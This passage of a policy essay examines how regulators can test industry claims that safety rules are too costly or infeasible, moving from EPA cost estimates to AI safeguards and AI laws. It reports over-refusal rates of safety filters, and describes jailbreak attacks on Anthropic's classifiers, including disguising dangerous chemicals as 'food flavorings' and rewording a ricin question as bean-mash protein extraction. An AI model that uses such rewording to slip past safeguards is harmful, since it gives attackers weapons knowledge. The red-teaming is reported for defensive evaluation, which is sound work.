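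Schink and Singer (2012), in *Economic Analysis of the Implications of Implementing EPA's Tier 3 Rules*, compared the two estimates item by item. About 80 percent of the gap in total cost came from capital and fixed charges, mainly because the estimates assumed different prices for one type of equipment. The oil industry's consultants assumed $6,537 per barrel of daily capacity, and the other firm assumed $1,830. Companies that build such equipment gave Schink and Singer figures from $1,500 to $2,500. Using the other firm's capital charges in the industry estimate lowered it from 1.9 cents to 1.4 cents.

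Makers of emission-control equipment paid for this analysis, and the companies that answered the question stood to gain from the rule. All these figures were forecasts, so they can't show who was right. For an earlier cut in gasoline sulfur, the trade association had predicted a cost of 2.6 cents a gallon and EPA 1.7 to 1.9. Schink and Singer found no statistically significant effect on pump prices afterwards. The rule could still have raised costs, because refiners may have absorbed them, and a 2-cent effect is hard to detect in a price that moved by more than a dollar over the period.

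Of the refiners' forecasts, the one about diesel clearly failed. In 2003 the same consultants predicted that a low-sulfur rule might help close up to 13 refineries by 2010 and leave production 601,000 barrels a day short of American demand. In 2010 production exceeded demand by 451,000 barrels a day. The recession probably reduced demand, but production was also a million barrels a day higher than the consultants had projected.

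The conclusions of these compilations tend to favor whoever commissioned them. Ruth Ruttenberg and Associates' *Not Too Costly, After All* (2004), written for the consumer group Public Citizen, concludes that actual costs have never reached industry's estimates. NADA, a truck dealers' association, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about EPA. Its *EPA Underestimated Emissions Control Costs for Model Year 2004-2010 Heavy-Duty Trucks* puts the true costs at two to five times the agency's predictions. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reports that truck prices rose by more than $21,000, compared with EPA's estimate of $5,000. The dealers took their figures from manufacturers' invoices, some of which listed a surcharge for emission controls. Manufacturers set these surcharges and may have charged more than the controls cost. A 2016 article from the Cato Institute argues that agencies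 generally understate costs and inflate benefits, but nearly all its evidence is about benefits.

### Why most estimates can be too high without being biased

Counting how often estimates are too high also has a statistical problem. Simpson (2011) points out in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* that estimates can be right on average even if most of them are too high.

Suppose an agency predicts that three similar rules will cost $100 million each. Two turn out to cost $50 million each and the third costs $200 million. The total is $300 million, as predicted, so the agency's estimates were right on average, even though two of the three were too high. But if a researcher divides each prediction by the actual cost, the ratios are 2, 2 and 0.5. Their average is 1.5, which makes it look as if the agency overestimated costs by 50%.

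Costs probably follow a lopsided pattern like this. Total cost is often a cost per plant multiplied by a number of plants. If each is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum, the product will be below its average about 60 percent of the time, because a very high total requires both to be high. Innovation may have a similar effect if firms usually find a cheap method but occasionally find none.

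Simpson, an economist at EPA, tried a test that avoids both problems. He could find usable totals for only 18 rules, eight of them Dutch and only one from EPA. The results were consistent with unbiased estimates, though a sample that small could easily miss a moderate bias. The estimates were also very inaccurate, ranging from about a fifth of the later cost to 11 times that cost. He concluded that it would be premature to revise agencies' estimates downward.

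His argument is less persuasive as a defense of industry. If an unbiased estimate is too high two times in three, the chance that all twelve that Hodges examined would be too high is less than 1 percent. But that calculation assumes that Hodges picked the rules without regard to the outcome, which nobody can be sure of. Industry estimates probably are biased upward, as their incentives would suggest, but we can't tell from the existing studies by how much.

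### Costs that agencies missed

*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) covers 28 published studies of 13 EPA rules. One of the three researchers works at a research institute and the other two at EPA, and the sample includes some of their own earlier studies. They could compare estimated and actual total costs for only three rules. EPA had probably overestimated the costs of two and was fairly accurate on the third, which covered sulfur dioxide. They declined to draw any general conclusion about whether EPA's estimates are too high or too low.

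The more useful finding is that for 10 of the 13 rules, firms complied using different methods from the ones EPA had expected, or used the expected ones to a different extent. EPA thought most car factories would meet a limit on paint fumes by installing expensive equipment to capture them. Instead, carmakers got their suppliers to reformulate the paint, and a single agreement could cover all of a company's plants. For a rule on arsenic in drinking water, EPA left out a treatment that was still in pilot tests, and many water systems later used it.

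The opposite mistake is to count on a technology that does not develop as expected. EPA expected a 2010 rule on renewable fuel to save money, partly because it assumed that gasoline would cost nearly twice as much per gallon as ethanol by 2022. But the two prices stayed close, and producers made less of the cheap ethanol from grasses and farm waste than EPA was counting on. EPA probably also underestimated the cost per vehicle of emissions inspections in Arizona and the cost of at least some types of cleaner locomotives.

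Agencies sometimes leave out a cost. Harrington and colleagues describe three hazardous-waste rules for which EPA did not count items such as batteries and fluorescent lamps because it wasn't sure the rules covered them. The rules did cover them, and when EPA later exempted these items, it estimated the savings at $200 million. When EPA banned the pesticide aldicarb, it correctly predicted which substitutes potato farmers would use but overestimated how well those substitutes would work. A virus spread through the crop, and the losses may have exceeded $100 million. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by assuming a cheap filter works as well as an expensive one.

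### Checking an invented estimate

Suppose a developer with revenue of $5 billion a year objects that the 99 percent virus filter would cost $1 billion over five years, an estimate it reached by multiplying a first-year cost of $200 million by five. All figures in this example are invented.

| Item in the developer's estimate | First year (millions) |
|---|---|
| Engineers and testing | $60 |
| New servers | $40 |
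| Computing power to run the filter | $50 |
| Staff to review blocked conversations | $20 |
| Lost sales to customers whose questions it wrongly blocks | $30 |

The official first has to establish the baseline, which is what would happen without the rule. Fraas and colleagues found that a wrong baseline was the most common source of error, affecting eight of the 13 rules. This developer already runs a weaker filter, which uses $15 million of computing power and $5 million of staff time a year. It also expects the number of conversations to grow by 25 percent a year with or without the rule.

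**A cost estimate should separate one-off costs from running costs.** The developer will build the filter only once, so the $100 million for engineers and servers counts once. The other items cost $100 million a year, which makes the five-year bill $600 million, not $1 billion.

**The estimate should exclude what the firm would spend anyway and anything it counted twice.** The firm would spend $20 million a year on the existing filter anyway, or $100 million over five years. The developer also calculated its computing costs at rental prices, which already cover the price of the servers, so the $40 million for new servers should be removed. It counted lost sales without subtracting the $10 million a year that serving those customers would have cost, so the actual loss is $20 million a year. The total is now $410 million.

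**Allowance for learning.** Suppose engineers can make the filter 20 percent cheaper to run per conversation each year. The extra computing power costs $35 million in the first year, and would cost about $14 million in the fifth if the number of conversations stayed the same. But that number is growing by 25 percent a year, so the annual cost stays at $35 million (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). An official who allowed for learning but forgot about growth would underestimate the cost. The assumed rate of learning should come from evidence, such as the measured costs of existing safeguards, because relying on a hopeful guess could repeat EPA's mistake with ethanol.

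**The estimate should be a range.** In the low case, the filter gets cheaper as expected, the number of conversations doesn't grow, and half the affected customers stay. In the high case, the filter never gets cheaper, engineers have to start again after the first design fails, and 50% more customers leave than expected.

| Five-year cost (millions) | Developer's claim | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
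| Engineers and testing | $300 | $60 | $60 | $120 |
| New servers | $200 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Computing power | $250 | $118 | $175 | $287 |
| Review staff | $100 | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| Lost customers | $150 | $50 | $100 | $150 |
| Total | $1,000 | $303 | $410 | $632 |

Computing power accounts for about half the difference between the low and high cases, so a month of test data on it would be worth more than a long argument about staff. The official should be suspicious of an estimate if the developer or the regulator chose the design because it looked cheapest on paper. Some estimates are too low by chance, and the design that looks cheapest is more likely to have one of those. Harrington and colleagues mention this as one reason public construction projects so often go over budget.

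**The official should compare the cost with revenue.** The central estimate is $82 million a year, or 1.6 percent of the developer's revenue. The high estimate is 2.5 percent, and the original claim was 4 percent. None of these looks ruinous for this company, but the $60 million of engineering would be a much greater burden on a small developer. Revenue is only a rough guide. A company already losing money can describe almost any cost as unbearable, so the official should also ask whether customers would pay more or investors would cover the difference.

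**The official should compare the cost with the harm avoided.** Assume an attack with the virus would cause $50 billion of damage. The filter's central cost is about $82 million, or 0.16 percent of that damage, so the filter is worth it if it lowers the annual chance of an attack by more than 0.16 percentage points. The threshold rises to 0.25 points at the high estimate and 0.4 at the developer's original figure. As with the size of the harm, experts need only agree whether the true reduction is above or below these thresholds. For this comparison, the official should count what users lose instead of the developer's lost profit. Society loses very little when a biologist moves to a rival that answers the question just as well, even though the developer loses a customer.

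### Why no fixed discount is justified

The right discount depends on how carefully a company made its estimate, so halving every estimate on the assumption that industry exaggerates would be much quicker but unreliable. In the invented case, halving would turn $1 billion into $500 million, which is still above the central estimate. If a more careful rival with the same costs had made none of those mistakes and filed an estimate of $410 million, halving it would give $205 million, which is well below even the low case.

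Developers would also adapt. If they knew the regulator halved every figure, they could double their estimates first, and the halving would hurt only those who gave honest estimates.

The historical studies can't supply the right percentage by which to discount a developer's estimate. The best-documented ones measure agencies' errors, and those that measure industry's errors mostly use cases picked for convenience or to make a point. Part of the apparent exaggeration comes from firms that spent less than predicted because they didn't comply, so a discount based on those cases would understate the cost of compliance. The errors also vary so much that an average would be a poor guide to any particular estimate, and nobody knows whether the cost of AI safeguards falls faster or more slowly than the cost of scrubbers and paint did.

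A regulator could eventually work out a correction for AI if it kept records of forecasts and results. Fraas and colleagues recommend that when an agency adopts a rule, it decide which results to measure, when to measure them, and against what baseline. For the virus filter, the regulator would record the developer's forecast for each item in the table and collect the actual figures a year or two later. After a few dozen comparisons, it would know which items developers usually get wrong and whether some developers are more reliable than others.

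## AI developers' claims set against measured results

No records yet seem to include both an AI developer's forecast of a safeguard's cost and what that safeguard later cost. But developers and their allies have claimed in writing several times that safety measures are infeasible, and researchers have measured the cost and effectiveness of a few safeguards. The claims and measurements rarely concern the same safeguard, so most comparisons between them are indirect.

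### Objections to SB 1047

Several claims date from 2024, when California's legislature was considering SB 1047. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, that SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". This is a claim about competitiveness, although it concerns California and the United States rather than OpenAI itself. OpenAI never said it could not do what the bill required. Its main argument was that the federal government should regulate frontier models instead.

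Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized any provision of the bill and had acknowledged that it was implementable, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener infers a lot from OpenAI's silence, since a company can withhold an objection for tactical reasons. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody found out whether engineers would have left. OpenAI has since published a document on how its practices align with a later California law on frontier AI. It can evidently operate under some state regulation, but the two laws differ, so this doesn't show that its prediction about SB 1047 was wrong.

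Meta objected to the bill partly because of its timing. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, who criticized the bill for "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". He also said that it put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", meaning developers that let anyone download and modify their models.

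Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, objected to the bill jointly with the research group EleutherAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They wrote that developers would have to certify outcomes that are "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify". They also complained that the bill left "reasonable assurance" open-ended, specifying only that the term did not mean full or practical certainty.

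R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* said that developers would have to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused", which no developer could do. But Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, describes a milder requirement. A developer could either "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its model had certain dangerous abilities, or adopt safeguards and a plan that gave reasonable assurance against critical harm. The coalition's argument is sound, but it applies to a stricter bill than the one Weil describes. Before testing an infeasibility claim, an official should check that it concerns what the rule requires.

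### The filter that became practical

The AI safeguard with the best published measurements, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, closely resembles the hypothetical virus filter. The classifiers are AI models that monitor conversations with Claude, Anthropic's main model, and block dangerous ones. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples it generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

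*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype filter that blocked requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of all traffic on Claude's website. Anthropic conceded in its public announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), that such a system "might not be practical to deploy". A developer who claimed at that point that a robust filter would ruin the product would have been right about the prototype.

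Sharma and colleagues had already built a better version with a smaller classifier model, a longer list of harmless topics and new thresholds for blocking. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run Claude. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent.

The fall from 44 percent to 0.38 percent overstates the progress, because the improved version covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the new method to the prototype's full range of topics, the resulting system refused about 1.74 percent of traffic. The new method's security was also less certain, because the people who attacked the prototype never tested the new method. Anthropic put a chemical-weapons version online for a week in February 2025, and it withstood attacks for five days. On the last two days, four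 participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues redesigned the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The old system checked questions and answers separately, so an attacker could tell Claude to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" and the answer would look harmless. A new "exchange" classifier read both together but used 50 percent more compute. To reduce this, the team screened all traffic with a lighter classifier and sent only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. They then replaced the lighter classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no compute and passed on only about 5.5 percent of traffic.

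| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1 percent as much computing as running Claude Opus 4. It also claims an 87 percent drop in refusals, from the 0.38 percent reported in 2025 to 0.05 percent. But the drop is only about a third when compared with the old system in the paper's table, and both intermediate designs refused less often than the final one.

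The cost saving is much better established than the security gain. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts. At the old system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, and would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. Expert testers outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, although this took considerable effort and automated tools.

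These results would make it hard for the invented developer to insist that 96 percent is the best anyone can do. When Cunningham and colleagues replayed about 7,000 recorded attacks, only about 1.4 percent succeeded against a probe alone, and fewer succeeded against a probe combined with a small classifier. But the people who wrote those attacks weren't trying to beat this probe, and attackers who can adapt will do better. A percentage may also be the wrong target, because an attacker who finds one universal jailbreak can keep using it.

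A filter with a low average refusal rate can still refuse some users much more often than others. A rate of 0.05 percent is one conversation in 2,000. But if 1 percent of conversations are about biology or chemistry, and all the refusals occur there, the filter refuses 5 percent of those conversations. Both teams saw signs of this. Sharma and colleagues found that the extra refusals were more noticeable for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. A regulator should therefore ask for the refusal rate among doctors and biologists as well as the overall rate.

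Anthropic's own staff made these measurements. They ran the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the overhead figures come from a commercial model rather than a small research one. Outsiders cannot repeat the probe experiment without access to Claude's internal activations.

Outsiders can test separate classifiers, and the results can differ widely between them. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compares a small classifier trained on biomedical text with Llama Guard 3, a general-purpose filter more than 20 times its size. The small classifier caught 98.9 percent of dangerous biology prompts and wrongly refused 0.3 percent of harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 caught 84.5 percent and wrongly refused 11.3 percent. The test used only 300 harmless prompts, so the small classifier's 0.3 percent is a single mistake, and its true rate could be nearly 2 percent. Even so, a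 developer that had tried only general-purpose filters could honestly but wrongly report that a biology filter refuses too many legitimate questions.

### Filtering the training data

A conversation filter is of little use for an open model, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter, so open developers had a fair reason to worry about SB 1047. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a safeguard that stays with the model. EleutherAI, which had signed the letter with Mozilla a year earlier, worked on the study with the UK AI Security Institute.

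In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data so that the model would never learn the material. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier then decided which of these to drop. The classifier used about 0.83 percent as much computing power as training. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips, which would cost less than $9,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour.

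The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about dangerous biology, more than ten times what earlier protections had withstood. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information it finds with a search tool, and none of the defenses in the study withstood retraining and search together. The study therefore doesn't refute what Mozilla and its co-signers said about certifying outcomes, though it does refute any broader claim that open developers can do nothing.

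Nobody has published a test of this method at frontier scale. O'Brien and colleagues used models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half the questions on a multiple-choice biology test. These models were not competitive even with other open models of their size.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering became more effective as models grew, which gives some reason for optimism about larger models. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed individual medical tokens from its training data, it handled medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent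 to training with 1/30 of the computing power. The trend may continue, but relying on it for a frontier model would require a forecast like the one EPA made about Chrysler's catalysts.

Other experiments are smaller or have less certain results. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a way of confining unwanted knowledge to a removable part of the model, but only on models with 64 million and 254 million parameters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) covers models that work with proteins instead of text. The researchers had the resources to train each model only once, so they cannot be sure the differences between model sizes are real.

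Frontier developers could probably settle the question themselves, since Rathi and Radford report that most of them already do some basic data filtering. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. A year later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the amount of data filtered and the computing power used to filter it among the details developers often leave out. If a developer that already filters its data tells a regulator that better filtering would cost too much, the regulator should ask for these figures first.

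### Watermarks, tests and audits

A watermark lets people identify AI output. For text, the developer slightly shifts the model's choices among likely next words, in a pattern that a detector can recognize. In October 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* on a commercial-scale test of the company's own method. Across nearly 20 million Gemini responses, users rated watermarked and ordinary text about equally. This is good evidence against a claim that watermarks noticeably spoil the text. It doesn't show that a watermark will survive attempts to remove it, and translating or thoroughly rewriting the text may be enough to do so.

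Outside testing can be cheap. Anthropic paid $95,000 in bounties for those 4,720 hours of attacks on its prototype, or about $20 an hour, excluding staff and computing costs.

Skilled auditors cost more. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed took about 27 person-weeks, or $270,000 at an assumed $10,000 a week. Ten such audits a year would cost about 0.05 percent of revenue for the developer with $5 billion in revenue and more than 5 percent for a company with $50 million. The developer's staff would also have to spend time answering questions.

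Most published estimates of compliance costs are for AI systems other than frontier models. In 2021, consultants to the European Commission estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the quality management system required by the proposed AI Act, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. These were forecasts for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so they are of little use for estimating what a frontier developer would pay.

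### Claims that one firm cannot act alone

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written claims about competition into their safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

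Beyond the loss of customers, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies this collective action problem as the main justification for the change. Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen", so its claim is a prediction, and it would be hard to test because a developer would have to pause to find out what happens.

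The claim does not cover every safeguard. Anthropic also promises to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its original ones, whatever its rivals do, so it evidently thinks it can maintain them without its rivals doing the same, even if it can't pause for long on its own. If a rival adopts a significantly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to do as well, but it will not necessarily delay a model until it succeeds.

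OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and determine that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, and a regulator might require much the same of a firm seeking a waiver. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them, as Ethyl once decided whether its critics had proved their case against lead.

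If these competitive claims are true, they are a better argument for a rule that binds every developer than for an exemption for one. Anthropic roughly agrees, saying it would probably be best for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers. A regulator who hears such a claim can therefore ask whether the developer would still object if its rivals had to comply too. The developer might still object if some rivals were in countries the rule could not reach.

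### When a rival does better

A working product from one company undermines another's claim that nobody can build one, as Honda's engine did in the dispute over exhaust limits. Filters for dangerous biology prompts already differ enough in performance to make such comparisons useful. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* reports that Google's ShieldGemma caught only 50.9 percent of the test prompts, far fewer than Meta's Llama Guard or a small biomedical classifier. The company selling the weakest of these filters could hardly tell a regulator that catching 80 percent is impossible.

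A developer could run a specialized filter alongside its general-purpose one, even if it argues that its product is different because the general filter has to cover many subjects and the biomedical classifier only one. The biomedical classifier is small enough that this should take little compute. If a developer says that a specialized filter would fail on its own traffic, its records should show whether it tried one.

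Improving one result may also worsen another. Someone who cited the security of Anthropic's prototype but not its refusal rate could make a rule look feasible when no usable product could meet it. Combining results from different companies carries a similar risk. If one developer had the most secure filter and another had the fewest wrongful refusals, a rule that demanded both might still be infeasible, because neither company would have shown that one filter can achieve both.

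The regulator should therefore ask how many legitimate questions the better filter refuses, how much it slows the model down and what it costs to run. If it does as well as the other filter on all of these, the claim of impossibility is probably false. The regulator may still need to give the other developer time, because a developer can't tell from a competitor's score how the competitor achieved it. Developers will also learn to do well on any public test that regulators rely on, so some of the test prompts should stay secret.

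### Claims of impossibility that have held up

Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never help someone do harm. Anthropic noted in 2025 that researchers had described attacks of this kind more than ten years earlier, and that it still knew of no fully robust system in commercial use. Testing can't guarantee this either. If testers made 198,000 attempts and all of them failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 66,000. Some attacks also use questions that sound innocent. One of the more successful attacks on Anthropic's prototype reworded a question about extracting the poison ricin as one about getting protein from bean mash. A filter that blocked every such question would also block many ordinary chemistry questions.

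This partly supports Mozilla's complaint about "reasonable assurance." If a law rules out certainty as the standard but does not define what is enough, a developer can't tell whether its filter complies. A numerical target for a specified test would fix that.

A complete explanation of how a frontier model works also appears to be out of reach for now. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers do not yet fully understand even how training data relates to the abilities a model develops. But partial knowledge can be useful. The linear probe in Anthropic's filter uses Claude's internal numbers without a full explanation of them. A law that required a full explanation would probably be infeasible today, but one that required monitoring of internal activity might be feasible.

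Developers also have a reasonable case when a rule would require them to remove a dangerous ability closely tied to a useful one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives the example of attacking and defending computer systems, where it is unclear whether filtering training data can remove one skill and leave the other. Filtering also seems better at removing broad areas of knowledge than narrower behaviors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering does little to stop a model from producing toxic text, which requires no precise knowledge.

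Weil, who supported SB 1047, agreed with its critics that nobody knew how to make frontier systems reliably safe. He concluded that developers should pay for any harm their systems cause, even if they took the required precautions.

### How few claims anyone has tested

| Claim | Kind | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024: SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive away engineers | Competitive | None, because the bill never took effect |
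| Meta, 2024: the bill required developers to meet standards that did not exist | Timing | No direct test; later measurements could help in writing such standards |
| Mozilla and others, 2024: developers could hardly certify outcomes | Technical | Right about guarantees; filtered training data offers partial protection |
| R Street Institute coalition, 2024: no misuse could be allowed | Technical | Right that nobody could guarantee this, but the bill seems to have required less |
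| Anthropic, 2025: the prototype filter might be impractical | Technical and economic | True of the prototype; a later design costs about 1 percent |
| OpenAI, 2025: it may need to relax safeguards if a rival has none | Competitive | No direct test |
| Anthropic, 2026: it cannot follow its industry-wide recommendations alone | Competitive | None; the situation has not arisen |

Claims that an absolute goal, such as preventing all misuse, is infeasible have held up best. The claim about the cost of a particular design was out of date within a year. Nobody has tested the claims about competition, which regulators may hear most often from now on because both companies have made them part of their policies.

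One overturned claim is not much to generalize from, and this case was unusual because Anthropic wanted the filter, openly described the prototype's flaws and then paid its own engineers to fix them. A developer trying to avoid a requirement has no such reason to keep working on a safety measure.

The published measurements are probably not typical either. Developers have more reason to announce a safeguard that worked than one that failed, which would make safeguards in general look cheaper and more effective than they are. But a developer that found a cheap safeguard and decided not to use it would have little reason to publish that result.

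## Writing the burden into AI law, with exemptions and deadlines

Most AI laws and bills assign someone to assess danger, but hardly any specify who must prove that a safeguard is infeasible. By early December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had enacted laws covering frontier models. Congress had several bills and drafts but had passed none.

### State laws that hold developers to their own plans

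California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation and would have to prove the violation in court.

SB 53 lets developers choose their own safeguards, so feasibility seldom comes up. A developer that thinks a 99 percent virus filter is impossible can leave it out of its plan. If it promises the filter and later gives up, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to accept the justification. The law also forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A false infeasibility claim might fall under that ban, but the state would have to show that it was false.

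SB 53 shifts the burden of proof to the developer in whistleblower cases. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their firing, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. The legislature could have shifted the burden for safeguards too, but it did not.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban. It would have led to arguments about feasibility, because a risk looks less reasonable when a cheap safeguard would remove it.

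Illinois went further than either state by requiring annual outside audits. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6 and the audits begin in 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. Three technology trade groups called the audits premature, saying there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or accepted safety standards.

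This infeasibility claim is about timing, and the legislature responded by allowing about eighteen months for preparation. The NYU center adds that the requirement will encourage people to become auditors and develop methods. It also points out that the audits are modest, since they check only whether a developer followed its own plan. That makes them easier to carry out, but it rewards developers for promising little. An auditor cannot check whether a developer has kept a commitment such as "we may also solicit external expert input".

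### "As far as technically feasible" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is unusual because it mentions feasibility directly. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Companies that generate images or text must mark the output as artificial, and the marking must be robust "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

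The Act doesn't expressly assign the burden of proving infeasibility. But the maker of a high-risk system must demonstrate on request that the system complies, so a company that relies on the feasibility wording would probably have to produce the evidence. The reference to the state of the art should also let regulators cite one company's success as evidence that a measure is feasible. If "state of the art" comes to mean common practice, however, every company would be excused when none had tried very hard.

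For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act puts more of the burden on developers. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computing power, and the developer can rebut this only with "sufficiently substantiated arguments". Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer that follows neither an approved code of practice nor an official European standard must show that it complies by other adequate means.

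### The federal bills

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a summary of a revised version in November. Three House members published the SAFE AI Act on December 2, and it is still a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The current Congress ends in early January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

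*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares MONITOR, the revised FRONTIER Act and SAFE. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. MONITOR would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet government standards, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

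SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If that liability applies regardless of how careful the developer was, the developer will have to pay for harm even if it shows that preventing the harm was infeasible.

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) calls a model's risk mitigation acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model could pass without a feasible safeguard. Suppose a model brings $10 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion in damage, an expected loss of $500 million. An $82 million filter that halved the risk would prevent $250 million in expected damage, far more than it costs, but the model would pass the test without it. The definition does cover dangerous models that nobody can make safer, because the decision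 then depends on whether the benefits are large enough.

| Text and status | Who must show danger or safety | Rule on infeasibility |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: in force | The developer assesses its own risks; the state must prove violations | None |
| New York RAISE Act: takes effect January 2027 | Much the same | None |
| Illinois SB 315: audits from 2028 | The developer, checked by an outside auditor against its own plan | None in published summaries |
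| EU AI Act: partly in force | The developer must rebut a presumption of risk for the largest models | Some duties apply only as far as technically feasible; burden implied |
| Revised FRONTIER Act: not passed | Licensed outside verifiers assess the developer | None in published summaries; the July text weighs benefits against risk |
| MONITOR Act: introduced December 3 | The developer needs approval | None in published summaries |
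| SAFE AI Act: discussion draft | Government evaluators test the model | None in published summaries |
| Anthropic's draft: not introduced | The Commerce Department must convince a court | None in published summaries; the court considers the harm from blocking |

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care. This would bring in feasibility indirectly, because courts usually judge reasonable care partly by which precautions were available and what they cost. In an ordinary American negligence case, the injured person has to prove that the defendant failed to take a reasonable precaution.

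### Approval first, or a court first

When the evidence is unclear, MONITOR would presumably keep a model off the market until someone is satisfied that it is safe enough, while the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would let the model stay on the market unless the government wins in court.

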